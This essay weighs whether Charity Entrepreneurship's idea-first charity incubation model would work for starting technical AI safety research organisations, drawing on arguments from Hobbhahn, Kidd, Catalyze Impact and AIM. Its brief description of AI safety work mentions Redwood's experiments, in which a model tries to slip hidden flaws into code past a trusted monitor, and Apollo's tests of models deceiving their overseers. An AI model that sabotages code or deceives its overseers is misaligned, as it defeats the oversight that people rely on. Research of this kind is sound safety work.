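# Whether the Charity Entrepreneurship incubation model transfers to technical AI safety research

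## How the charity incubation model works

Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) is a training programme that starts new charities. Its staff work out which charities are missing, recruit founders, and help them raise their first money. Since 2023, a number of people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, have argued for a similar programme to start research organisations, and some have tried to run one. The question is whether a method built for charities also works for technical research on AI safety.

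Ambitious Impact (AIM) runs Charity Entrepreneurship (CE). AIM was itself formerly called Charity Entrepreneurship, so older documents often use that name for both. AIM has worked mostly on global health and development, animal welfare, biosecurity and projects that support effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing good that achieve the most per dollar or hour, according to the entry *Ambitious Impact* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

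CE is an incubator, which means it helps people start new organisations, whereas an accelerator speeds up existing ones. It is also idea-first, meaning that its staff choose the idea for an organisation before they know who will found it. Most programmes for business start-ups expect founders to arrive with an idea.

Ambitious Impact (AIM) counts more than 50 charities launched since 2018, which have raised about $68 million. Its totals for people reached are less consistent. AIM's *Fund the next generation of the world's most effective charities*, a page for donors, gives 75 million, while Charity Entrepreneurship's *Launch a charity that could transform animal welfare*, a page for applicants, gives 35 million. Charity Entrepreneurship's call for applications to its February 2026 cohort gives both numbers, probably because someone updated only one of them. The claims about value for money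 also differ. According to the donor page, AIM's strongest charities do 20 to 30 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to poor people. According to the call for applications, many AIM charities do "as much as 20 to 60 times" better than the top charities of GiveWell, the best-known American charity evaluator. GiveWell rates its top charities well above cash, so the second claim is much larger.

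### From several hundred ideas to a handful

Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) starts work on a round's ideas more than half a year before the founders arrive. In the first half of 2025, for instance, it studied climate and global health ideas for people who would start training in February 2026. For an earlier round, four staff and several research fellows spent six months in late 2022 and early 2023 working on a list of over 300 ideas.

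Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2023-2024* gives a fair picture of how it selects ideas for new charities, though the details change from year to year. Staff first collect 150 to 400 ideas from experts, organisations in the field and wide reading. Two researchers independently rate each idea, taking 2 to 12 minutes, and about 50 ideas remain. For each of those, the team spends 40 minutes looking for evidence (randomised trials, national data, recommendations from evaluators), 15 minutes scoring the ways a new charity could fail, and 30 minutes roughly calculating the good done per dollar, which it compares with a benchmark. That leaves about 15 ideas. For each one, the team interviews at least one expert, lists up to six considerations that might rule it out, and spends 90 minutes on each consideration.

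Five to ten ideas reach the last and longest stage, a deep study that takes 700 to 900 hours in total. The researchers trace the causal chain from what the charity would do to the people it would help, assess the evidence for each link, compare countries, carry out a full cost-effectiveness analysis and ask whether there is room for a new organisation. Two to four ideas remain at the end. The stages add up to roughly 1,200 to 1,400 hours per round, about three-fifths of it in the deep study.

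CE applies its criteria in a fixed order. An idea must first beat a bar, which for global health policy was five times the cost-effectiveness of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that hands out bed nets. CE then considers the quality of the evidence, the number of ways a new charity could fail, and variety across the set of ideas, in that order. Expected value (the size of the possible benefit weighted by its probability) comes last. Joey Savoie, Ambitious Impact's co-founder and its chief executive until December 2025, defended this caution in a Q&A for the organisation in September 2025. He said he accepts risk but discounts uncertain models of expected value because, in his experience, effects tend to shrink towards nothing as the evidence improves.

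The central tool is the cost-effectiveness estimate, a calculation of how much good a given sum buys. In health the usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, and a charity does well if it prevents many DALYs for little money. For example, First Embrace, a charity that came out of the programme in late 2025, plans to set up hospital wards in Kano State, Nigeria, for kangaroo care, in which mothers hold underweight newborns skin to skin. In its announcement of the charity, Charity Entrepreneurship cites more than 20 randomised trials of the practice and projects that a first-year pilot with 600 newborns will save 156 lives at $1,536 each, or $23 per DALY prevented.

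Checking that calculation gives fewer lives saved. The announcement suggests that up to 30% of such babies die without the care, and AIM's donor page gives an effect of about a third of deaths prevented for another of its kangaroo-care charities. If both figures apply here, caring for 600 babies saves about 60 lives, and the same budget works out at around $4,000 a life. The founders must be assuming a larger effect or counting more babies. The estimate is uncertain, but an outsider with the trial results can find the uncertain assumptions and dispute them.

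Other recommendations have less evidence behind them. Charity Entrepreneurship's researchers estimated that a charity persuading governments and food companies to cut salt would avert 866 DALYs per $1,000 in Indonesia, or a little over a dollar per DALY. They called their model speculative and said the evidence, mostly studies that followed populations over time, was "not very high-quality", though about what they would expect for a policy idea.

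CE publishes reports on the ideas it recommends, and each founder pair starts from a research and implementation report that took its staff at least 80 hours.

AIM has recently loosened this part of the model for its first round devoted wholly to animal welfare, which starts in February 2027. Its researchers are assessing more than 100 "frontier problems" and will mostly recommend problems for founders to solve, with a few worked-out ideas for those who prefer them. When it opened applications, AIM explained that animal welfare has far fewer well-evidenced interventions that nobody is already pursuing. Founders will get three extra paid months after the training to explore a problem and test approaches before they ask for seed money, because AIM worried that a proposal written at the end of the training would bear little resemblance to what they ended up doing. Offers go out in December 2026,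 so there are no results yet.

### Finding the founders

The application has five steps and should take no more than ten hours. In the animal round, candidates fill in a form, do a three-hour task comparing their career options, record a half-hour interview, do a second three-hour task on founding skills, and have an hour-long conversation about how they reason about impact and evidence. Savoie considers the founders the best predictor of how a charity turns out, ahead of the idea.

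Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) requires no particular degree or work history. Its *Incubation Program* includes the line "Nobody comes onto the program qualified to start a charity". Two of CE's favourite examples are Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla, who had spent 15 years in investment banking and private equity, and Aaron Boddy, who was a business analyst in Britain's National Health Service. Neither had worked on animal welfare when they founded the Shrimp Welfare Project, which gives shrimp producers equipment to stun the animals before slaughter. CE picks generalists like them for their drive, judgement and ability to run things.

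In that September 2025 session, Savoie said he would "definitely" choose an entrepreneur with no research skill over a researcher with no entrepreneurial skill. Research skill is a bonus because most participants take up an idea that CE's researchers have already studied at length. He added that academics as a group had struggled in the programme, and that AIM had at first overvalued experience in a charity's field and undervalued hard work.

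### Eight weeks of training, a partner and an idea

AIM scheduled three cohorts for 2026, the most it had planned for a single year. The first was for animal welfare, global health and climate. The second, in June and July, was for charities that improve philanthropy, and the third, from mid-September, was for global health. Charity Entrepreneurship expected more applicants to bring their own ideas to the philanthropy cohort. The standard course lasts about eight weeks, mostly online, with two weeks together in London, and AIM covers participants' costs.

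Participants learn by doing the early work of a charity in 42 projects, which they complete with partners. They review the evidence for an intervention, write its theory of change (the steps by which the work is supposed to lead to the result), estimate its cost-effectiveness, plan a pilot and draw up a one-year budget. They also receive instruction in practical tasks such as registering a legal entity, hiring and fundraising.

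The projects also help participants choose a co-founder. Participants work with a series of potential partners and tell staff each week whom they liked working with and which ideas they prefer. CE's description, reproduced on the grants-listing site fundsforNGOs, also lists individual calls with every potential co-founder and, at the end, advice on pairings from senior staff. Alumni tell CE that the matching was the most valuable part of the programme.

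Co-founder pairs and ideas also have to suit each other, and some ideas are left without founders. Charity Entrepreneurship gave several reasons for this in 2026. A problem such as high blood pressure among older people in middle-income countries may not excite anyone. A participant may be unable to live where the charity would have to work, or may find that the co-founder who suits them best is a better fit for a different idea. Fashions within a cohort also affect which ideas are chosen. CE offers the leftover ideas again in later rounds. For September 2026, it had four new recommendations, on sugar taxes, pain relief, depression and contraception, and then added several from earlier rounds, including the salt charity.

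### The seed grant and afterwards

At the end of the course, each pair writes a proposal and pitches it to the seed network, a group of donors AIM brought together to make first grants. Twice a year, the members receive research reports and proposals for four to eight charities, attend a short meeting, and individually decide which to fund. Most spend 2 to 10 hours on each round and give $10,000 to $200,000 a year.

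By AIM's figures, about 95% of pitched projects now receive seed funding. Recent grants run from $150,000 to $190,000, and they have been growing. The five charities in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Presenting five new charities from our 2025 Spring cohort!* (2025) raised over $650,000, or about $130,000 each, while the four that CE announced in December 2025, including First Embrace, shared $696,000, or about $174,000 each. The number of charities per round varies. AIM's *Presenting nine new charities* reported a record in early 2024, compared with an average of five in earlier years.

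After a charity launches, AIM continues to help with mentoring, operations and desk space in London, and its charities share templates and a monthly call. People who finish the program without founding a charity often take jobs at charities that earlier cohorts started.

About 20% of the charities close within two years of the seed stage, and Savoie estimates that about a third become leaders in their field. The seed grant pays for roughly the first year. AIM calls the next period the hardest, when a charity has early results but too short a record for the large funders. AIM looks for donors who will make mid-stage grants of $50,000 to $300,000 to support charities through this period. The charities depend heavily on this later funding. Charity Entrepreneurship reported early in 2026 that it had disbursed $3.6 million in seed grants, about a twentieth of what its charities have raised in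 all.

### What a technical AI safety organisation does

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they don't. The part that deals with the aims a system acquires in training is called alignment research. Writing laws for AI or advising governments is separate work, usually called AI governance.

METR, in Berkeley, California, measures what AI systems can do on their own. One of its methods is to time skilled people on software tasks, then find the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, studies how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be working against its operators. In one series of experiments, its researchers had a strong model try to insert hidden flaws into code while a weaker, trusted model checked for them. Apollo Research, in London,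 builds test scenarios in which a model could reach its goal by deceiving the people in charge of it, and records how often the model deceives them.

Day to day, a technical AI safety organization resembles a small university laboratory with more software engineers. Researchers choose a question, design an experiment to answer it, write the code, and run it on one or more AI models. The output often reflects a bug or has some uninteresting explanation, so they fix the problem and run the experiment again. Then they write up the results and show them to people who will look for flaws. Salaries and computing power take most of the budget. The director recruits researchers whom AI companies would also like to hire, raises money, negotiates access to companies' models, and decides which lines of work to drop.

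A technical AI safety project produces a paper, a test that others can run, or a piece of software. Over several years, the projects should add up to a research agenda, a connected programme of questions and methods. The founders of First Embrace know before they start that kangaroo care saves babies, and their job is to deliver it cheaply and well in Kano. A research organisation's plan for its second year, by contrast, depends on what it finds in its first, and nobody can reliably estimate the benefit beforehand.

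### What the model relies on

CE's method works, to the extent it does, because of features of the problems AIM chose to work on. Four of these features affect whether the method would transfer to AI safety.

A central team can pick the idea because others have already produced the evidence. CE's researchers relied on existing trials of kangaroo care rather than running their own. The 40 minutes they give each surviving idea would be of little use in a field without such evidence. CE will accept weaker studies, as it did for the salt charity, and AIM changed its procedure for the animal round, where outside evidence was mostly lacking.

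Eight weeks is enough to teach a capable generalist, such as a banker or a business analyst, to run a pilot when someone else has already done the hard work of deciding what to pilot. Savoie's preference for entrepreneurs over researchers follows from this, but it would be odd in an organisation whose product is research.

A charity that fails mostly wastes money. Savoie thinks charities worry too much about doing harm, which he calls "pretty rare", and too little about achieving almost nothing with their funds, which he calls "very common". If he is right, a donor can treat the seed network as a portfolio. When one charity in five closes, the donor loses under $200,000 and two people lose some months of work, but a single success can make up for many such closures.

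Finally, outsiders can judge success for themselves and pay for growth. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which CE incubated in 2020, works with governments to get lead out of paint. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, estimates that the project protects a child for $1.66. GiveWell judged Ansh, a kangaroo-care charity in India from the 2023 programme, to be 13 times as cost-effective as its benchmark and gave it a grant to expand. Even in global health, money can be slow to arrive, as AIM's appeal for mid-stage donors shows, but the field has a recognised measure of success and large funders who act on it.

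The disputes over an incubator for technical AI safety research turn on whether these conditions hold there too.

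## The case for copying the model

Most people who want a programme like CE for AI safety argue that the field has many more capable applicants than jobs and that its organisations grow too slowly to hire them, so somebody should start new ones. In *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI*, a forum user called Yanni guessed that there was one job for every hundred talented people who wanted one, and worried that some of the rest would work on making AI more powerful instead.

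Marius Hobbhahn made the fullest version of the argument in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (September 2023). He had recently founded Apollo Research and warned readers that this biased him. He conceded that founding an organisation is normally a bad idea, because it is smarter to join an existing one, learn from the people there and help it grow, but he thought AI safety was not in a normal state.

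### Able people with nowhere to go

Hobbhahn's evidence came mostly from hiring. Apollo had just opened a recruitment round, and he judged that its applicants alone could staff "a handful of new orgs". Many of them could have worked at Google or Meta, or already did. Apollo had no track record yet, so he supposed better-known groups were rejecting even stronger people. Training programmes, including SERI MATS (now MATS), which places junior researchers with experienced mentors, were also turning good candidates away.

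Hobbhahn guessed that the field had 2 to 20 suitable people for every place. The low figure covers people who could contribute within a month of starting work, and the high one covers those who could do so within six months with decent mentorship. He said he had no solid method, and he kept the underlying numbers private. The guess may be too high, because someone rejected by Anthropic, Redwood and SERI MATS could be counted three times. The figure of 20 also assumes a supply of mentors that he agreed the field did not have.

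The usual fallback for people who can't find a job is a grant to do research alone, which Hobbhahn called a band-aid. People with families or established careers rarely take the risk, women seem less willing to than men (he had only anecdotes for this), and most people work better in a team. A new organisation can hire all of these people, even though few of them would start one. Charity Entrepreneurship makes the same argument for founding charities.

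Hobbhahn also estimated how fast the field should grow, in a passage he labelled speculative. Suppose making advanced AI safe is about as hard as the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people, or the Apollo programme, which employed 400,000. A field of 100 to 500 full-time workers would then have to grow about a thousandfold. If AI that transforms the economy arrives around 2040, that means growing tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn expected it by 2033 or earlier and wanted most of the growth to happen before then, so his target was tenfold every two years. He thought a handful of existing organisations could manage tenfold growth in four years, but not in two. His estimate depends heavily on the comparison with Apollo, and nobody knows whether alignment research could be divided into 100,000 jobs. Even a much smaller target would require fast growth, though.

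His argument about failure is close to how CE thinks about its own charities. Even if more than half of the new organisations failed, he argued, the field would lose little, because most of their staff would otherwise not be working on AI safety. They could take what they had learned to another organisation. He wasn't persuaded by the objection that new groups would tie up people who could do more at the leading AI companies, since those companies have the money, status and computing power to hire almost anyone away.

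This is convincing for a junior engineer whom nobody else would hire, but less so for the person in charge, who by Hobbhahn's own account is the sort of researcher the big labs usually get first. The cost is also significant. He wanted funders to advertise a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 a person for a year, for groups of up to five. A full group would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million, roughly three to nine times a recent CE seed grant. Ten full groups would have taken a noticeable share of the "high double-digit millions" he thought the main funders spent on AI safety each year.

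### Agendas and mentors

A common reply to Hobbhahn was that the field lacked good research agendas, and that organisations would follow once those existed. He thought this was technically true, but people typically develop agendas over years under a good mentor or in academia, and then a large AI company hires them and they never start an organisation. Funders who wait for a founder with a finished agenda will therefore wait a long time.

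He argued that people can learn to lead research by doing it. He knew many people who had never led a project but whom he would trust with an agenda for 3 to 10 people, though they would make plenty of mistakes at first. A new group also does not need an original idea in its first year. It can replicate or extend published results, or take on projects that established organisations have no time for, and its own ideas will come out of that work.

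Hobbhahn named two fairly junior researchers whose work he would have backed with $500,000 or more for a year. One of them, Kaarel, already led the research at Cadenza Labs, a small group formed during SERI MATS, and a colleague commented on Hobbhahn's post that the group was looking for money. So at least one team of the kind he described existed and lacked funding, though it had found its co-founders and agenda without an incubator.

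Hobbhahn gave a similar answer to people who said that mentorship was the real bottleneck. He agreed that it was a big one, but said that "great mentors don't fall from the sky". Every senior researcher was once junior, and some newcomers had managed people in other industries. Many of the best potential mentors worked at large companies, where they had little reason to take on beginners. New organisations would give people somewhere to learn and practise mentoring.

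Both replies assume that a field develops leaders by having people lead, which is plausible but takes time. A new group needs advice from senior people long before it produces its own, and Hobbhahn's suggestion that such people are happy to help "if you ask nicely" is more plausible for five new groups than for fifty. He also responded to the worry that new organisations might speed up dangerous AI, mainly by arguing that small ones can't afford to train leading models.

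### Whether the complaint still holds

Hobbhahn was describing 2023, and the field has changed a good deal since, but others have kept making the case. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that applications from would-be mentors were growing by 50% a year and applications from would-be researchers even faster, while the number of working researchers grew by only 25%. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about ten years. Kidd hoped for growth of 10 to 100 times within eight years.

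Kidd's explanation is mostly about status. He argued that people in AI safety admire researchers and prolific writers, and that these roles pay well, so people who could found an organisation do research instead. He added that funders had sometimes deliberately slowed young organisations down, and that incubators had arrived late. He answered the objection that great founders don't need help by saying that Y Combinator, the best-known accelerator for business start-ups, has produced some great companies. That doesn't settle whether founders need help, because those companies might have done well anyway. Kidd acknowledged that his post contained "a lot of hot takes" and that he had a conflict of interest.

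One commenter told Kidd that anyone who only wants a bigger field should join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, because they can all take on large numbers of people. If that is right, Hobbhahn's premise is wrong. But existing organisations have good reasons to grow slowly. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post had asked around and heard that large organisations are harder to manage, slower to change direction, and tie their teams' reputations together.

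Better evidence comes from MATS Research, for which John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Organisations still could not take in the talented juniors entering the field, mainly because there were too few senior people, each of whom can supervise only a few others. Even organisations with money hired only people who needed almost no supervision. Interviewees also expected AI tools to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years. These are impressions, and MATS chose whom to interview. Still, they support Hobbhahn's point about people being turned away. The shortage of mentors is a problem for his case, though, because a new organisation that needs an experienced research lead has to find one in the same small group.

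More recent figures support this. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet 2,000 to 2,500 people should complete one in 2026. That is at least four times the number Hobbhahn thought worked on alignment full time in 2023. The review also lists operations jobs, especially senior ones, among the hardest to fill, whereas Hobbhahn had said he was no longer worried about them. It found no systematic data on founders, so nobody knows how many of the surplus applicants could start an organisation.

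Some of what Hobbhahn asked for now exists. He wanted a standard playbook for founders, and in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026) announced a web page listing incubators, investors and organisations that will legally host a new project. They think a lack of organisations is at least part of what holds the field back. Short programmes for founders have appeared too. In *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch*, keesbrinkmans (2026), who organised a two-week co-founding sprint in San Francisco, reports filling 30 places in under a week and having to reject strong candidates. The open call brought five sign-ups in its first two days, three of them spam, and the places were filled by emailing hand-picked people. People willing to found an AI safety organisation seem to exist, but an incubator may have to go and find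 them.

### Catalyze Impact's version

Catalyze Impact, a non-profit that Alexandra Bos started in 2023, built a programme on this argument. Bos had applied to CE the year before and reached about the top 3% of more than 1,000 applicants. The plan she and her colleagues wrote, *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*, came out of a comparison of dozens of ways to strengthen the field.

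Catalyze Impact's reasoning is close to Hobbhahn's. It argued that there were too few jobs, so talented researchers worked alone or left for other work. Senior people from other fields stayed away because they did not want to support a family and pay a mortgage on research grants. Existing organisations were not growing fast enough, often because growth is hard and not always good for them, and Catalyze did not expect this to change. It described its programme as "similar to Charity Entrepreneurship's program" when it invited people to express interest.

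Catalyze planned for up to 20 people to spend a month online and two months together in London. They would attend workshops, work with different potential co-founders, meet advisers, and pitch to a group of seed donors at the end. Catalyze wanted at least eight researchers and eight entrepreneurs, so that a typical team would have one of each. It budgeted $635,000, or about $32,000 a participant, before any organisation received a grant.

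Catalyze Impact's plan left out the first step of CE's method, in which staff choose the ideas. Researchers would instead apply with a proposed direction, and a panel of outside experts would judge how promising it was, whether it could grow, and whether it had a clear path to making AI safer. The targets for success also differed. Catalyze wanted 30% of its organisations to raise more than $1 million within a year, and the group to present at least four papers at leading machine-learning conferences within two years. These targets measure whether funders and reviewers like the work, whereas CE can also rely on its cost-effectiveness estimates. The first full programme ran in the winter of 2024–25, later and on less money than planned, and Catalyze introduced eleven organisations from it.

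### What an incubator adds

All of this supports having more organisations, but it doesn't show that an incubator is the way to get them, since funders could offer Hobbhahn's starter packages to anyone with a decent plan. The case for an incubator depends on whether CE makes its founders more successful than they would otherwise have been.

The number that best supports copying the model comes from Joey Savoie, who said in *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie* (September 2025) that about a third of CE's charities become leaders in their field, compared with roughly a tenth of those from other effective altruism founders or other incubators. He gave most of the credit to pairing founders with each other and with ideas, and thought training, mentorship and community helped new charities avoid predictable mistakes. But he also attributed part of the gap to reputation, because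 some funders he knows and some of the best job candidates prefer an AIM charity to an identical one from elsewhere. He said AIM's charities might even be "a bit too advantaged".

Savoie was running the programme when he judged both groups, and he didn't define "field leading" or say which other charities he had in mind. The groups also differ in more than their training. CE picks its founders from a large pool, and people who get through ten hours of tests and interviews might have founded good charities by themselves. If one in five would have done so, the programme's contribution falls from about 23 percentage points to 13. CE also steers founders towards neglected problems, where a charity may lead its field partly because it has few rivals. A fairer test would follow the applicants who narrowly missed a place and see how their charities did.

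Critics of CE raised similar doubts in 2023, when it estimated in *After launch how are CE charities progressing* that 40% of its charities matched or beat the most cost-effective ones in their fields. One commenter found the success rates "implausibly good". Another asked whether the measurement was circular, since CE first decides that an idea is excellent and then counts a charity that carries it out as a success. Savoie agreed that this was a real concern and said a better test was whether independent evaluators such as GiveWell and Founders Pledge rated the charities highly. Some evaluators do rate CE charities highly, as with Ansh and the Lead Exposure Elimination Project. These ratings are good evidence that CE can produce excellent charities, but they don't show how many of those charities would have existed anyway.

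In *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), an interview with the large funder Coefficient Giving, Savoie's successor, Samantha Kagel, says that about 85% of participants get seed funding and about a quarter of the charities close within two years. The figures on AIM's own pages are more flattering, at 95% of projects and a fifth of charities. Kagel thinks a higher closure rate could be better, because a charity that carries on for years with middling results is worse than one that shuts.

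### The parts that don't depend on the cause

Kagel sorts CE's failures by whether the idea or the team failed. The Maternal Health Initiative closed because its idea failed. Its own data showed that the studies behind its work with new mothers had tracked the wrong outcomes. Other charities had good ideas but teams that couldn't carry them out, often because of conflict between the co-founders.

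CE's desk research helps to rule out bad ideas, but only in fields with enough evidence to review. The rest of the programme, which mostly helps to prevent bad teams, seems most likely to work in AI safety, because distrust between two cofounders can ruin a research laboratory as well as a vaccination charity.

Pairing is the clearest example. CE now tries to get trial partners to disagree early, so that staff can see how they handle conflict and bad pairs can split before they raise money. This method doesn't depend on the cause area. AI safety programmes, including the San Francisco sprint, have already adopted pairing without the rest of CE's model. *Programs*, from the AI safety course provider BlueDot, lists another such programme, Incubator Week, in which people spend five days finding out whether they would make good co-founders, with up to $200,000 on offer. Pairing does need enough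 people to choose from. Catalyze worried that even cutting its cohort from 20 to 16 would leave more participants without a partner.

A fixed deadline helps because it gets funders, founders and potential staff to act at the same time. Hobbhahn suspected that funders were waiting for good proposals while potential founders waited for signs of money. Many people were also "lurking", ready to join an organisation if somebody else committed to starting it. An incubation programme has a start date, participants who have cleared their calendars, and a pitch to donors at the end. Founders without a ready-made idea probably need more than CE's eight weeks, though, and Catalyze planned on three months from the start.

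Peers are useful to people founding an organisation in any field. In a CE cohort, though, they may be working on unrelated problems such as sugar taxes. Participants in a programme devoted to AI safety could also criticise one another's research, so they might benefit more from their peers than CE participants do.

Credibility with funders may be the most valuable part of the model and is the hardest to copy. When Hobbhahn published his argument, Ajeya Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, who worked mainly on grants for technical AI safety research. She replied that she would welcome some new organisations but set a higher bar for funding someone to start one than for funding that person's training, because new organisations with young founders often bring complications. She didn't have the staff to examine them all. An incubator that had already watched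 the founders work for three months could save a funder in her position a lot of effort.

That only works if the funder trusts the incubator's judgement, and a new incubator has no record like CE's. Also, CE's seed donors judge proposals for themselves, which donors in AI safety may find hard to do. Those who join Catalyze Impact's *AI safety seed funding network* can leave the decision to specialists.

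## The case against copying it, and the case for a specialised version

AIM already has the record with funders that a new AI safety incubator would lack, so it is the obvious organisation to run one, but it has refused since at least 2023. The reasons it first gave were mostly about AI and hardly at all about incubators, though people sometimes take the refusal as expert opinion that such a programme would fail. The better arguments against a straight copy come from people who think some kind of incubator should exist.

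### Why AIM refused

When Yanni asked in October 2023 why AI safety had no programme like CE, Savoie replied that CE did not expect ever to work on AI, however much money was available, and had already turned down several offers of funding. A commenter, Elliot Davies, suspected that the real reason was doubt about whether AI safety mattered. Savoie answered that no one on CE's staff, including himself, ranked AI as their top cause, and that their reasons were mostly something close to "epistemic scepticism". Davies pointed out that a cause can be important without being anyone's top cause, and asked whether Savoie personally thought effective altruists should work on AI safety. Savoie did not answer that question in the thread.

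Epistemic scepticism is doubt about whether anyone can know enough about a question to act on the answer. Savoie discounts uncertain models of expected value, especially when they conflict with other kinds of evidence. The usual case for AI safety research rests on such a model. It multiplies the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened by the number of people it would affect, and then by the small amount one research group might reduce the risk. The case for kangaroo care also uses a model, but trials support its conclusion. Somebody who reasons like Savoie will give AI safety low priority, even without a view on whether co-founder pairing would suit it.

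The question came up again when AIM began helping people start businesses. Yanni complained in *Ambitious Impact launches a for-profit accelerator* that AIM had entered a crowded commercial field before doing anything for AI safety. Yanni suspected that insiders knew why AI safety organisations were hard to start and would not discuss it in public. Several commenters preferred a simpler explanation, that AIM doesn't rate the cause highly. They were probably right, and if so, AIM's refusal to work on AI safety is weak evidence about whether its method would work there.

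The commenters who doubted the method had other reasons. One noted that Redwood Research had raised over $20 million in roughly its first two years, so a lack of support for new organisations might not be the problem. Redwood may have been exceptional, and the same commenter acknowledged that funders might have become stricter since. Another pointed to a shortage of people who can manage research.

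AIM's position has changed somewhat under Samantha Kagel, Savoie's successor. Aidan Alexander, who is new to the leadership team, rejects the idea that AIM would switch to AI safety if it took AI seriously. He says AIM has "close to zero institutional knowledge" of the field and doesn't know how to research ideas there or how a new organisation should find its direction. By switching, he argues, it would also lose the use of much of what it has learned about starting its current kinds of charities.

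This objection differs from Savoie's, and it bears on whether the model transfers. If CE's skill lay mainly in choosing and training founders, AIM could hire a few AI researchers and carry on, but Alexander evidently thinks much of that skill lies in knowing the cause areas.

He also thinks AIM can help other people do it. AIM has started working closely with Catalyze Impact, which has former AIM people on its staff and now works from AIM's London office. AIM's executives are setting aside time to advise new incubators, the founder of a South American incubator is shadowing the CE programme, and AIM may pilot a version for people who want to start their own incubators. So AIM now treats at least part of its method as teachable to people in another field, though Alexander adds that incubation "can very easily go badly".

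### Savoie's advice to would-be incubators

Savoie had said something about the mechanism in 2023, when he wondered why other incubators had produced so little even though AI safety had plenty of money and unused talent. He suggested two documents as the best answers. One was his own May 2023 advice to people starting incubators, and the other was a retrospective on the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, a year-long attempt to start organisations concerned with humanity's long-run future.

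In the advice, Savoie wrote that individuals and donors often asked CE about a version for another cause or region. He doubted that most of these would help, because new charities lack very good founders and funding for their second to fifth years, and these versions would supply neither. He guessed that fewer than 5% of people are suited to founding a non-profit. At CE, the best fifth of founders produced most of the impact, and the vetting had identified them fairly accurately in advance. CE put the correlation between its vetting and charities' results two years later at about 0.7. That would be remarkably high for any selection test, though CE's own judgement presumably influenced both measures. Savoie estimated that going from 30 founders a year to 50 might increase CE's impact by only 20%, while the extra charities would compete with the good ones for donors, staff and mentors.

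Savoie's other reason is that a charity makes hundreds of decisions, and he thinks their effects multiply. A strong pair of founders with an excellent idea will still fall behind the best charities if they launch in the wrong country. Suppose that ten decisions matter and a charity gets each of them 90% right. If the effects added up, it would achieve 90% of what was possible. If they multiply, it achieves about 35%, and at 80% on each decision it achieves only 11%. He therefore discourages people from building what he calls a "CE light", a shorter or cheaper programme that serves more founders. One reader who had recently proposed such a programme to him wrote that the post had changed their mind, since there was little point in helping a charity that was 80% good launch sooner.

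Savoie's example is Fortify Health, a charity that adds nutrients to flour in India. Early on, the founders could have switched to something the government already supported, which would have made their funding and results more secure but was less cost-effective. They stayed with flour, and GiveWell went on to support them. Savoie thinks 95% of non-profits would have taken the safer option. The founders of a research group face similar temptations, for instance when a funder likes one of their projects and they believe in another. But they have to choose without a cost-effectiveness estimate, so an incubator can't train them to base the decision on one, as CE trains its founders to do.

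Savoie's view of failure is hard to reconcile with that of Marius Hobbhahn, who thought AI safety would lose little if more than half of its new organisations failed. Savoie accepts that approach for business, where one success in ten can pay for the rest. But charity donors have limited money and don't reliably give it to the best performers, so a mediocre charity can use up funds that a better one needed. Both could be right about their own fields. A charity that does an existing charity's job less well adds almost nothing, but a middling research group may still publish one result or tool that everybody else uses, so weak decisions probably do less harm to a research group than Savoie's model implies. His point about competition for staff and mentors, however, applies fully to AI safety.

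He advises those who still want to start an incubator to spend a lot on a few organisations, plan for each one's first three years and not just its first three months, and keep a narrow focus. CE began with two causes it knew very well and added more only after some success. Almost every would-be incubator that contacts him wants to cover too much.

He then asks applicants how many successful projects they have founded. CE's team had helped to start or run several charities before CE existed, including Fortify Health and New Incentives, which GiveWell later recommended, and he says this was the only reason anyone listened to them at first. He also asks whether applicants understand that the job is closer to being a personal assistant to a group of charities than to doing research, and whether they can spot talent that others miss, which they could show by having hired overlooked people who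 then did brilliantly. He thinks 19 out of 20 people would do better to found an ordinary project.

Savoie has an interest here, since other incubators' charities would compete with his for money, and most of his evidence comes from CE's own records. Still, people with no stake in CE would probably agree that founders learn more from somebody who has founded something. Such mentors are hard to find in AI safety, because few people have built a successful research organisation in the field and most of those who have are busy running it.

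### Which organisations a programme would create

A commenter on Catalyze's 2023 announcement of its pilot raised a problem that even a well-run incubator would have. The commenter separated three claims: that an ideal world would have many more AI safety organisations, that the world would improve if many new ones started now, and that it would improve if somebody set up a programme to start them. The commenter accepted the first and thought the other two might be true. Most of the evidence about rejected applicants and slow hiring supports the first claim, but the case for Catalyze depended on the third.

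The commenter worried mainly about which organisations the programme would produce. The value of research organisations probably varies by a factor of a hundred or so, and some do harm, so an incubator's effect depends mostly on whether it helps a few unusually good ones get started. The pressures that shaped the current field will also shape its new organisations, because people tend to have skills that existing employers want and to propose projects that funders already understand. If a programme makes every kind of organisation somewhat easier to start, founders will still mostly start the easy kinds. To change the mix, it would have to make the hardest kinds much easier to start, for example by spending a lot of time with people whose ideas are promising but hard to explain, until others can understand those ideas.

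Short programmes make this worse. A founder with three months to produce a convincing plan will choose something easy to explain in that time, which is usually something others are already doing. The commenter thought Hobbhahn made the same mistake when he suggested that new groups without an agenda could spend a year replicating published work or extending other people's. His suggestion left out the option of spending that year trying to understand the problem and looking for new approaches.

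Short-term funding adds to the pressure. If a group has money for six months of exploration and chooses a risky approach, it may have nothing to show at the end and have to close. The commenter suggested that two years of guaranteed money was a more realistic minimum, and that funders who weren't sure about an organisation could still promise to support its people for longer than they fund the organisation.

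Catalyze replied that some of these points were valid and that it would consider them. The criticisms are hard to test, because nobody can list the organisations that a programme's format discouraged. But the mechanism is plausible, and AIM's decision to add paid months of exploration to its animal welfare round suggests it sees a similar danger.

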